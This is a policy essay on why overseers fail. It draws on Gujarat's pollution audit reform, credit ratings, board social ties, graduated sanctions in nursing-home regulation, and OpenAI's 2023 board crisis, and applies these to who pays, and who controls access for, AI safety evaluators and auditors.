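Engineering colleges did the repeat checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Toward the end of the second year they also checked a sample of the ordinary plants without telling the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels.

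Auditors reported that 7% of the ordinary plants exceeded the limit for particulates from their boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their particulate readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% for the colleges. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, but suspiciously many particulate readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants with the reformed audit than at the others. The improvement therefore didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. This result also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues set out to test, that auditors are psychologically unable to stay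 impartial toward clients, whatever their incentives.

Plants with reformed audits also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few plants with ordinary audits had extremely high readings, and capping them reduces the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had reason to think those high readings were genuine, since these plants had long records of violations.

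Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Honest reports probably had little effect on the other plants because the regulator seldom punished smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

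The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool and fixed fee, and the repeat checks, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them together. The parts also depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still report inaccurately, and checks are a weak deterrent if a lenient reputation still wins clients. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped just as the bonus began, which suggests it had its own effect, but the researchers didn't assign it at random and something else may have changed at the same time.

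By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. But the trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they checked. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the researchers later promoted the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

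### Whether reputation keeps reviewers honest

Defenders of client-paid review reply that a reviewer's main asset is its credibility. If everyone knows that a reviewer approves anything, its approval is worthless, and clients will stop paying for it. In the example above, a reviewer with a valuable reputation stands to lose more than $10 million.

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. A few large firms dominate the business, and a borrower's default eventually exposes a bad grade. Many institutions can buy only highly rated bonds, so a low grade can work much like a refusal. Investors once paid for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that between those dates Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard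 & Poor's to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

Duflo and colleagues cite two later studies that support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Better information at the issuer-paid agency would not easily explain that pattern. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of debt. The team that monitored the securities judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

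Reputation encourages accurate reviews only if mistakes come to light soon and clearly enough for people to blame the reviewer, and if someone who wants accuracy influences which reviewer gets the work. In Gujarat there was some sign that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but most plants needed only a cheap document to file, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely read them.

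The risk of loss makes a reviewer strict only if it falls on the people who make the decision. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. No single client was worth risking the firm's reputation, and the scandal destroyed the firm in 2002. But Enron was an enormous client for the Houston partners who handled the account, so they had a strong reason to be lenient.

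### The terms on which AI evaluators work

For some of the best-known reviewers of AI models, access matters more than money. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. Its donors presumably want candid findings, so concern for its reputation gives it a reason to be candid. METR cannot block a release and can only withhold a favorable report.

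In voluntary testing, the developer decides which version of a model the evaluator receives, for how long, and with what background information. The evaluator usually picks its own tests within those limits. The developer can also decline to share its next model, so even an evaluator that cares only about safety might soften a paragraph to keep access for another year, and might even be right to do so. But the same choice comes up with each new model, and an evaluator that always protects its access will never publish anything that puts that access at risk.

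Developers sometimes have a say over publication as well. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. It said this was not true of its other published reports. Some review was reasonable because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, but a right to approve the whole text goes further than a right to remove secrets. There is no public sign that OpenAI used its approval right to change METR's conclusions, though readers would have no way of knowing if it had.

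Access also depends on individual employees. METR lost its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation when OpenAI dismissed Korbak.

Government evaluators don't depend on developers for pay, but they may still need their consent to get access. In May 2026 the US government announced that it would get access to new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release under negotiated agreements, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). The following month President Trump signed an order directing agencies to ask AI companies for early access, according to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework for these voluntary reviews, even as officials were about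 to brief companies on it. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell who sets the scope of a review or who may release its results.

### Auditors under the White House accord and the Illinois law

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed an AI safety accord with Trump. They promised to set up internal controls, to partner with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls work, and to have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December they agreed that each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets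 deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post).

If each company hires its own auditor, it presumably selects and pays that auditor too, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The accord may be weaker than Gujarat's system in some respects. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant, while these auditors report to a committee of the client's own board. The accord names no auditors and isn't legally binding, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

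Some of the sharpest criticism comes from auditors themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out the major risks, and still keep its promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on audit quality. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careful auditors need rules to stop careless ones from undercutting them. Both have a commercial interest in stricter rules, since Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and strict entry rules tend to favor established firms. But Gujarat's audit prices, well below the cost of an honest audit, show that the fear of undercutting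 is realistic.

Qualifications and disclosure would probably help less than Desai hopes. Gujarat already required qualified auditors, limited how long they could serve one plant and threatened to decertify those who cheated. The reform that worked stopped plants from choosing and paying their auditors, and added checks that auditors expected.

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits a legal duty. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These developers can't lawfully skip an audit when they expect a bad result. But a duty to have an audit doesn't stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and Gujarat's audits were compulsory too. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues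 knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. If Illinois developers choose and pay their own auditors, the law will leave the main conflict of interest in place.

An AI version of the Gujarat reform might have developers pay into a common fund, a public body assign auditors, and a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. It would be harder to run because AI has few qualified evaluators and little agreement on what to measure, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and a standard way to measure pollution. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a lot of time. That would suit AI, but it would also give the auditor and the developer more time to grow close.

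### Axon's ethics board

Financial independence is of limited use to reviewers without veto power. In 2018 Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts that could only advise. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In May 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much broader plan to develop Taser drones that could be stationed in schools. The board objected publicly, and on 6 June nine of its 12 members announced their resignations.

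Smith had paused the project the day before, knowing that some members were leaving. Their objections very likely contributed to his decision, but others had also widely criticized the plan, so it's hard to say how much the resignations added. By resigning, the reviewers also lost their influence over everything else Axon made. Members can resign only once, and those who resign over a bad decision tend to be the ones most likely to object to the next. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which the board had persuaded the company to hold back six years earlier.

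## Social ties and the cost of speaking first

An overseer whose pay and seat are secure may still fail to object, for social reasons. Friendship, shared background or gratitude can make him judge management's conduct so leniently that he sees nothing to object to. Or he may have doubts but stay silent because nobody else is objecting and he concludes that his colleagues don't share them. These problems need different remedies, because filling a board with strangers would reduce the favoritism but probably make the silence worse.

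### Friends of the chief executive

The usual tests of board independence don't measure friendship. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) also counted social ties at Fortune 100 companies, such as a shared university, home region or military service. They found that 87% of boards passed the usual test, but only 62% were also socially independent. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less, tied pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to replace them when performance was poor. These ties are a rough measure of friendship, since two graduates of the same university may never have met.

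Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, followed 2,083 American companies from 2000 to 2007. They counted a tie if a director and the chief executive served together at another company, had worked for the same employer, had attended the same school at the same time, or were active in the same club or charity. Acquisitions are a good test of the effect of these ties because the chief executive usually proposes them and the board must approve them. Companies with more ties made more acquisitions, and their bids cost their own shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids.

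Weak companies may attract friendly boards, so Fracassi and Tate also looked at 967 independent directors who died or reached retirement age, 151 of whom had ties to the chief executive. Over the next few years, the company's market value relative to its assets rose by about 10% when the departing director had ties and about 1% when the director had none. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gain was concentrated in companies whose shareholders had weak legal rights, which suggests that strong shareholder rights can partly make up for a friendly board.

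The evidence on acquisitions is mixed. In a large sample of American companies from 2000 to 2010, Lee (2012), in *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value*, found that those with more boardroom ties made fewer acquisitions. The claim that friendly boards approve more deals is therefore uncertain. The results for deaths and retirements are harder to dismiss, because neither event usually has much to do with how the company is performing.

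Boards gained independent directors under the stock exchange rules of 2003, but Fracassi and Tate found no significant change in the share of directors with ties to the chief executive.

Gratitude may have a similar effect. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* reports that chief executives receive more excess pay at companies that donate to charities linked to members of the pay committee. Future directors can also earn a chief executive's gratitude. Westphal and Stern's *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (2006) surveyed managers and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies and found that managers who flattered their chief executive, agreed with him and did him favors were more likely to get seats on other boards where he served. Managers without elite credentials had to do more of this to have the same chance. If newcomers had to be especially agreeable to get in,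 recruiting directors from a wider range of backgrounds may reduce deference less than reformers expect.

### When everyone waits for someone else

In the mid-1990s, a public health group in Denver called PEERS spent months of board meetings planning an illegal needle exchange. One outspoken member supported the plan. Mary Seawell, the vice president, and the seven others were uncomfortable with breaking the law, but none of them said so. "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did," she told the Stanford Social Innovation Review. When she finally objected, several others immediately agreed. The quarrel that followed eventually led to the group's end.

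Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when a person holds an opinion but mistakenly believes that others hold the opposite one. The social psychologist Floyd Allport developed the idea in the 1920s, according to *Pluralistic ignorance*, a history of the concept.

Suppose one director on a board of seven doubts a planned acquisition and thinks each of her six colleagues has a 60% chance of doubting it too, so she expects 3.6 allies. She is willing to object if she expects at least three, since three allies and her own vote make a majority. But she waits for someone else to speak first, and nobody does.

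| | Expected allies if she thinks doubters speak up half the time | Expected allies if she knows they speak up one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| After one silent meeting | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| After two silent meetings | 1.6 | 3.3 |

If her colleagues are as cautious as she is, she can infer almost nothing from their silence, and she should object. But although she knows she is silent out of caution, she takes their silence for agreement and keeps quiet. The other six then take her silence for agreement too.

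In *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, Westphal and Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors at more than 200 medium-sized American companies. When a company was doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy. They were then less likely to voice those concerns, and the board was less likely to change course.

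The problem was worse on boards where the outside directors had few friendships with each other and differed more in gender, education and career. Closeness helped, probably because friends discuss their views in private, although people often blame silence on groups being too close. In a study of S&P 1500 companies, summarized in the University of South Carolina's *Board Social Capital and CEO Pay*, the chief executive's pay also matched shareholders' returns better when independent directors had longer and stronger ties to other board members. Friendship among overseers therefore seems to have roughly the opposite effect of friendship with the chief executive, and a rule against all friendships would remove both effects.

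Some of the reluctance to go first is justified. *Keeping Directors in Line* (Westphal and Khanna, 2003) used a large survey and interviews to study directors who had taken part in changes that limited a chief executive's control, such as reforms to the board's structure. On their other boards, these directors were invited to fewer informal meetings, and colleagues asked for their advice less often and were less likely to build on their comments. Westphal and Stern point out that the people who shunned them were at companies the reform had not affected. Pressure from large investors did not reduce the shunning and may have increased it.

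Many of the directors who could shun a reformer are chief executives elsewhere. Westphal and Zajac argue in *Defections from the Inner Circle* that these directors usually protect fellow chief executives from stricter board oversight, but may support it once their own boards have become stricter with them.

This discomfort appears to be common. Corporate Board Member's *Breaking The Echo Chamber* cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC of more than 700 directors, over half of whom did not feel comfortable expressing dissent in the boardroom.

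### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

Public officials can be just as reluctant, even though the companies they supervise don't pay them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to examine how it had supervised large banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with the Fed's staff.

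New York Fed employees told David Beim in 2009 that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and so were less aggressive in looking for problems and following up on them. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one said, meaning that examiners had started to see things as the banks did. Examiners depended on bank employees for much of their information, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with them.

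Staff also described strong pressure for consensus inside the Fed. Rounds of internal discussion tended to weaken findings. Employees wanted to know what the boss thought before they gave an opinion, and some stopped raising points after managers had rejected a few. Nobody felt personally responsible for a decision that everyone had agreed to. An examiner could keep quiet out of sympathy for the bank or caution toward colleagues, and either kind of silence benefited the bank.

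Beim's evidence is limited because he interviewed people just after a disaster, when the culture was an obvious thing to blame, and because interviews can't show how many of the missed risks a bolder examiner would have caught. But a later case suggests that the habits persisted. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded her colleagues, and ProPublica and *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. After one meeting with Goldman about a deal that made the examiners uneasy, a colleague worried that hard questions might discourage the bank from telling them such things in future. The New York Fed, which had dismissed Segarra in 2012, rejected her allegations, and the excerpts are a small part of many hours of recordings.

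### When ties help

Management may tell a friendly overseer more, and trust makes it easier for a chief executive to ask for help. In *Collaboration in the Boardroom* (1999), Westphal surveyed 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors and found that social ties between them led to more advice and did not clearly reduce monitoring.

Breno Schmidt (2015), in *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions*, separated companies by what they needed from their boards. Investors reacted better to acquisitions by companies whose directors had ties to the chief executive when board advice was likely to be valuable, but worse when monitoring mattered more. This difference may help explain why studies that average over all companies have conflicting results.

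Directors with ties to a candidate can also know things about them that nobody has published. UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections* describes research finding that in continental Europe, where companies disclose less about executives, companies that hired a chief executive with connections to the board did better than those that hired one without. Where a candidate's record was already public, a director's personal knowledge added little.

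These benefits matter most to an overseer whose main job is to advise, and less to one whose job is to prevent a rare disaster, unless the ties bring him warnings he would not otherwise get.

### Shared circles in AI

AI safety is a small field, and some of its overseers, staff and critics have shared employers, funders and homes. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's announcement disclosed that he lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic with her brother.

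Helen Toner, who joined OpenAI's board in 2021, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also provided the $55 million that started the Georgetown research center that employed her, in 2019. It provided much of the early money for Redwood Research too, one of the two organizations that examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident.

These ties don't show that anyone judged badly, and Open Philanthropy's disclosure let readers take Karnofsky's ties into account. But the usual tests of independence would have missed most of them, because the money went from the director's employer to the company and the closest ties were personal.

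Barring everyone with such ties would leave few qualified overseers. It would also break up friendships among overseers, which seem to help. OpenAI's directors found out that Altman had reportedly given them conflicting accounts only because some of them compared notes. A more workable rule would require overseers to disclose close personal ties to management and to leave a decision to colleagues when a friend's job or reputation depends on it.

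A small field can also produce the kind of silence found at PEERS. A researcher who doubts a widely accepted safety argument may hear only agreement from colleagues, even though some of them share the doubt. But people who stay silent don't always misjudge what others think. Sutskever waited at least a year to propose Altman's removal because he believed most directors were on Altman's side, and he may well have been right.

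### Lowering the cost of dissent

Boards can make it easier to object by meeting regularly without management, as the New York Stock Exchange has required of listed companies since 2003. With a fixed schedule, no director has to ask for a meeting, which the chief executive might see as plotting. There is little direct evidence that these sessions improve decisions, because the rule was introduced with several others and its effect is hard to separate from theirs. PwC's *Unpacking board culture* also describes how directors save their concerns for the private session and leave the lead director to pass them on, which may never happen. A short written list of concerns, with a deadline for management's reply, would reduce that risk.

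A secret first vote deals with pluralistic ignorance more directly. If the members of the board of seven above wrote their views on anonymous slips before the discussion, every doubt would be revealed at once and nobody would have to go first. The best evidence comes from Solomon Asch's experiments, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. The participants went along with the group about 37% of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Conformity fell sharply when participants wrote their answers privately. However, line lengths are easier to judge than acquisitions, and the participants would never have to work with the group again.

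Records of real meetings offer some support. In 1993 the members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee learned that transcripts of their discussions would become public. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members were less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals afterward.

In a model of board discussion, the economist Nadya Malenko shows that pressure to conform can sometimes improve communication. A director who expects to vote with the majority has a strong reason to share what he knows beforehand, so that the majority makes the right decision. If he can vote his own way in secret, he may not bother to persuade anyone, so too much secrecy can weaken the discussion. Holding a secret vote before the discussion and an open one afterward would keep some of the advantages of each.

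Boards can also assign someone to disagree. NACD, an American association of corporate directors, recommends rotating the job of challenging settled assumptions, and Westphal suggests appointing a devil's advocate or having a leader read out anonymous written objections. Rotation keeps any one director from getting a reputation for being difficult. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* that groups thought less creatively when someone played devil's advocate than when someone really disagreed. Colleagues can discount an assigned objection as part of the job, so anonymous notes are probably the better choice when a board wants to know what its members think.

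## Powers too drastic to use

A board can know the facts, understand them and agree that the chief executive has gone too far, yet still have no suitable response. If its only remedy is to dismiss him, doing so may cause more damage than he did. This is a failure at the fourth stage, where the overseer needs a power that fits the case. Management usually knows which powers the overseer considers too damaging to use, and can plan with that in mind.

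### What happens after a refusal

A veto's strength depends on its fallback outcome, which is what happens if the overseer blocks a proposal and nobody agrees on a replacement. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled this for local officials, such as a school superintendent, who ask voters to approve a budget. The officials put a single figure on the ballot, which voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, the law sets what the schools get.

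The same reasoning applies to a company whose level of risk is measured on a line. Management's ideal point is 1, the overseer's is 0.3, and each side prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. If the overseer vetoes management's proposal, the company ends up at 0. The overseer will therefore accept anything up to 0.6, which is as far from its ideal as 0 is. Management knows this and proposes 0.6. The overseer approves, so no veto is observed.

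Now suppose a refusal would wreck the company, which moves the fallback to −0.5. This is 0.8 away from the overseer's ideal, so the overseer will accept anything up to 1.1. Management proposes 1 and gets all it wants, although the overseer's legal rights and opinions have not changed.

| Fallback | Most the overseer will accept | What management proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
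| −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Once the fallback reaches −0.4, the veto has no effect. Strictly speaking, the overseer in this example isn't deferring. Even a fully informed overseer with nothing to lose personally would prefer 1 to −0.5, so better information or braver directors would not help.

An overseer can even gain by giving up part of its veto. If voters must approve every dollar of school spending, a refusal leaves the schools with nothing, so they will approve a budget much larger than they want. If officials can spend a moderate amount without asking, voters can refuse anything more without leaving the schools unfunded. Similarly, a board can more easily reject a spending increase if last year's budget continues automatically than if the company can't pay anyone until the board approves a new one.

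Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon, where a school district could raise a certain amount without a vote. The limit was based on what the district had spent in 1916, plus 6% a year. If the model is right, districts with a low limit should have had larger budgets, other things being equal. The test was still in preparation when the paper appeared, so the paper offers no evidence for the model.

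The model also assumes that management knows exactly what the overseer will accept and that the two sides deal with each other only once. Real managers sometimes misjudge, so overseers refuse some proposals. An overseer who expects many more proposals may also refuse a tolerable one in the hope of better ones later.

Romer and Rosenthal's model can overstate overseers' power because its officials can't change what happens if a proposal is rejected. A company's management often can. It can make rejection more damaging by announcing a launch date, signing a contract with heavy penalties for withdrawal, or bringing a merger to the board the day before the offer expires. Employees can do the same by threatening to leave.

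### A ladder of smaller sanctions

*Responsive Regulation*, by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite (1992), argues that a government regulator whose only sanction is to close a firm will rarely use it. For example, taking a television station off the air is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offenses. The station knows this, so the threat has little credibility. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such a sanction to the death penalty for rape, which would lead juries that think the penalty excessive to acquit rapists.

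They recommend a range of sanctions that the regulator applies in order, moving up only when the firm fails to comply:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. temporary suspension of the firm's license
6. permanent loss of the license.

Most cases should end near the bottom, because the firm can see that the regulator would really take the next step. Rising penalties also discourage stalling. If the penalty stays the same however long a firm holds out, the firm may do better to keep negotiating than to comply.

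In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, a smaller sanction gives the overseer a better fallback. If the overseer can only close the company, an outcome at −0.5, it has to accept management's ideal of 1. If it can instead order a month's delay that leaves the company at 0.1, it can refuse anything above 0.5.

### Nursing homes before and after 1987

American nursing homes offer a test of this idea because Congress added intermediate penalties to a system that had almost none. Homes that accept patients under Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs mainly for older and poorer Americans, must meet federal standards. Until the late 1980s, nearly the only federal penalty for breaking them was expulsion from the programs. In 1986 an Institute of Medicine committee explained in the National Academies' *Enforcing Compliance with Federal Standards* that expulsion essentially put a home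 out of business. States rarely used it because they didn't want to close homes and move the residents.

GAO's *Medicare and Medicaid* (1987), a report by Congress's auditing agency, found that 41% of skilled nursing homes had failed at least one important health or safety requirement in three consecutive inspections. The agency also examined 26 homes with repeated problems. Inspectors had found violations serious enough for expulsion 26 times at 15 of these homes, but only three of those findings led to expulsion. Two of the three expelled homes were back in Medicaid within 76 days.

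Congress then authorized fines of up to $10,000 a day, temporary managers, state monitors and mandatory staff training, and made it easier to stop payments for new patients. The rules for using these penalties took effect only in 1995. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (1999) followed 74 homes picked from among the worst in four states.

| Penalty | Times the regulator gave notice | Times it never took effect |
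|---|---|---|
| No payment for new patients | 176 | 97 |
| Fine | 115 | 78 |
| Expulsion | 44 | 31 |

The new penalties got homes to fix their problems, but the improvement seldom lasted, and states reported 69 of the 74 homes for penalties again. A home usually had 15 to 20 days to correct a problem before a penalty took effect, so it could break the rules, fix the problem when caught, and avoid the penalty. Fines were meant to prevent this because they applied even after a correction. But the regulator couldn't collect a fine while the home was appealing, and by February 1999 more than 700 appeals were waiting. One Texas chain had appealed 62 of its 76 fines. Some of the fines in the table may therefore have taken effect later.

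The pattern continued at 63 homes that GAO reported on in 2007. Inspectors had cited them 444 times for harming residents, but over six years the homes had received only 69 immediate sanctions.

Federal fines against nursing homes are now common but usually small. Schumacher (2026), in *Just a Slap on the Wrist?*, counts 8,402 in 2023, about three-quarters of all federal enforcement actions against nursing homes that year. About 70% of the fined homes for which he had financial data paid less than half a percent of their yearly patient revenue. He notes that there has been little research on whether fines improve compliance.

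The nursing home record strongly supports the claim that officials avoid using a drastic penalty when they have no other. The evidence that smaller penalties solve the problem is much weaker, partly because the regulator so often failed to carry them out. The 1987 report contains a hint that they might work when enforced. Wisconsin fined both homes investigators examined there and collected the money, while Connecticut fined three homes and waived the fines for all of them. Fewer of Wisconsin's homes repeatedly failed important federal requirements than in any of the other four states studied, but five states are too few to show that the fines were the reason.

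### What OpenAI's board could have done before dismissal

Company boards and other overseers often have smaller powers too, though they don't always think of them as powers. The first four powers in the table below are drastic, and the rest are intermediate. OpenAI's 2023 board controlled the company, so it presumably had the legal right to use nearly all of them.

| Power | Likely result of using it | OpenAI's board in 2023 |
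|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | An interim leader and possibly a revolt | Used it on 17 November |
| Replace directors | Open conflict on the board | Available with enough votes |
| Block a sale | No buyer and perhaps no cash | Probably available for major deals |
| Halt a release | Lost revenue and a lead for rivals | Available if the board knew of the release |
| Delay a release | The same product, some weeks later | Available on the same condition |
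| Set conditions | The plan goes ahead in a changed form | Available |
| Require a second review | A later, better-informed decision | Available, but lawyers did one only after the dismissal |
| Publish an objection | A public dispute with the executive still in office | Available but risky |
| Cut pay | An unhappy chief executive | Of little use |

Cutting Altman's pay would have achieved little. He told the Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough for health insurance. A public objection would have been damaging while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Some overseers have fewer options. Anthropic's trustees, for example, act mainly by electing directors, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now require changes as well as halt a release.

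Conditions and a second review would have suited the 2023 board's complaints best. The directors didn't trust what Altman told them, so they could have required the company's safety reviewers to report to them directly. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati testified that Altman once falsely told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip this review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The directors could have ruled that only they could excuse a model from review. They could also have hired a law firm in October to investigate Sutskever's evidence and hear Altman's side, instead of leaving this to their successors.

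The directors had a serious reason to skip smaller steps, because each one would have warned Altman, who by Toner's account had already tried to get her removed. Until Sutskever joined the three independent directors, the insiders could block any of these measures with a tied vote. Afterward, Altman needed to win back only one of the four to restore the tie, and a two-month investigation would have given him plenty of time to do it.

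Even so, an investigation was probably the better choice. It might have given the directors evidence they could defend in public. At worst, Altman would have won and his critics would have lost their seats, which is roughly what happened anyway. The directors expected a smooth transition, so this was harder to see at the time.

An investigation would also have left the directors with a much better fallback. If they had rejected Altman's objections to it, he would have stayed in his job while the lawyers worked. After they dismissed him, rejecting his terms for returning risked losing the company. Murati said at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly to bring him back (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026, in Chinese). She was defending her own conduct, but other executives were giving the directors the same warning at the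 time.

### When an unused threat works

A drastic power can be effective even if nobody ever uses it. The overseer never refuses anything in either version of the example above, but its veto keeps management at 0.6 instead of 1 in the first version and has no effect in the second. This is because the overseer could accept the consequences of refusing only in the first version. Anyone who claims that an unused power is working should therefore be able to say what would happen if the overseer used it.

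Ayres and Braithwaite think drastic powers are valuable in the background. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators identified a group they call "benign big guns", which had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The country's central bank, for instance, could take over other banks but relied on persuasion. The study couldn't measure whether these regulators got better results than others. Braithwaite argues in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators can speak softly when they carry big sticks and, "crucially, a hierarchy of lesser sanctions". On this view, drastic powers support lesser sanctions but can't replace them.

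A threat deters someone only if he thinks the overseer might carry it out for that offense. Say a chief executive would gain $1 million by ignoring a safety condition, and dismissal would cost him $20 million. The threat deters him if he thinks the chance of dismissal is above 5%. He could plausibly think so if ignoring the condition could kill someone. If it merely means filing a test report late, he may put the chance at 1%, which makes the expected cost only $200,000. A 50% chance of losing a $3 million bonus would deter him much more.

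The threat also has to feel close. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that American nursing homes ease off after an inspection and work harder as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival follows the same pattern. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that homes improve care in response to an inspection but nearly all the changes disappear as soon as it ends. A chief executive whose board would consider dismissal only at an annual review may also ease off after each review and work harder before the next.

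A threat is much less effective once the overseer has tried to carry it out and failed. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator with a rarely used power may have to back down the first time it tries to use it. OpenAI's board backed down in 2023 after dismissing Sam Altman, which probably makes any later threat to dismiss him less credible.

### Small powers, overused or traded away

Small powers have the opposite weakness, because they are too easy to use. A safety committee that can delay any product will get the blame if a dangerous one is released, but it may face no consequences for delaying a safe one. Delaying ten products by a month each to catch one dangerous product is worthwhile only if the harm prevented exceeds the harm caused by ten months of delay. Frequent interference may also discourage management from developing or sharing good ideas, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

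This objection is strongest when the overseer is not harmed by delays and can impose as many as it likes. A limit of, say, three delays a year would make the committee save them for the cases that worry it most. Alternatively, each delay could expire after 30 days unless the committee gives written reasons for extending it.

Overseers can also bargain small powers away, as Connecticut did when it dropped fines in return for corrections. Such a trade is reasonable if the correction lasts and the overseer reimposes the penalty when it doesn't, but it works badly if the overseer ignores past behavior. In the late 1990s, the federal regulator gave expelled nursing homes a clean record when it readmitted them to Medicare, so a home with a bad history could benefit from expulsion.

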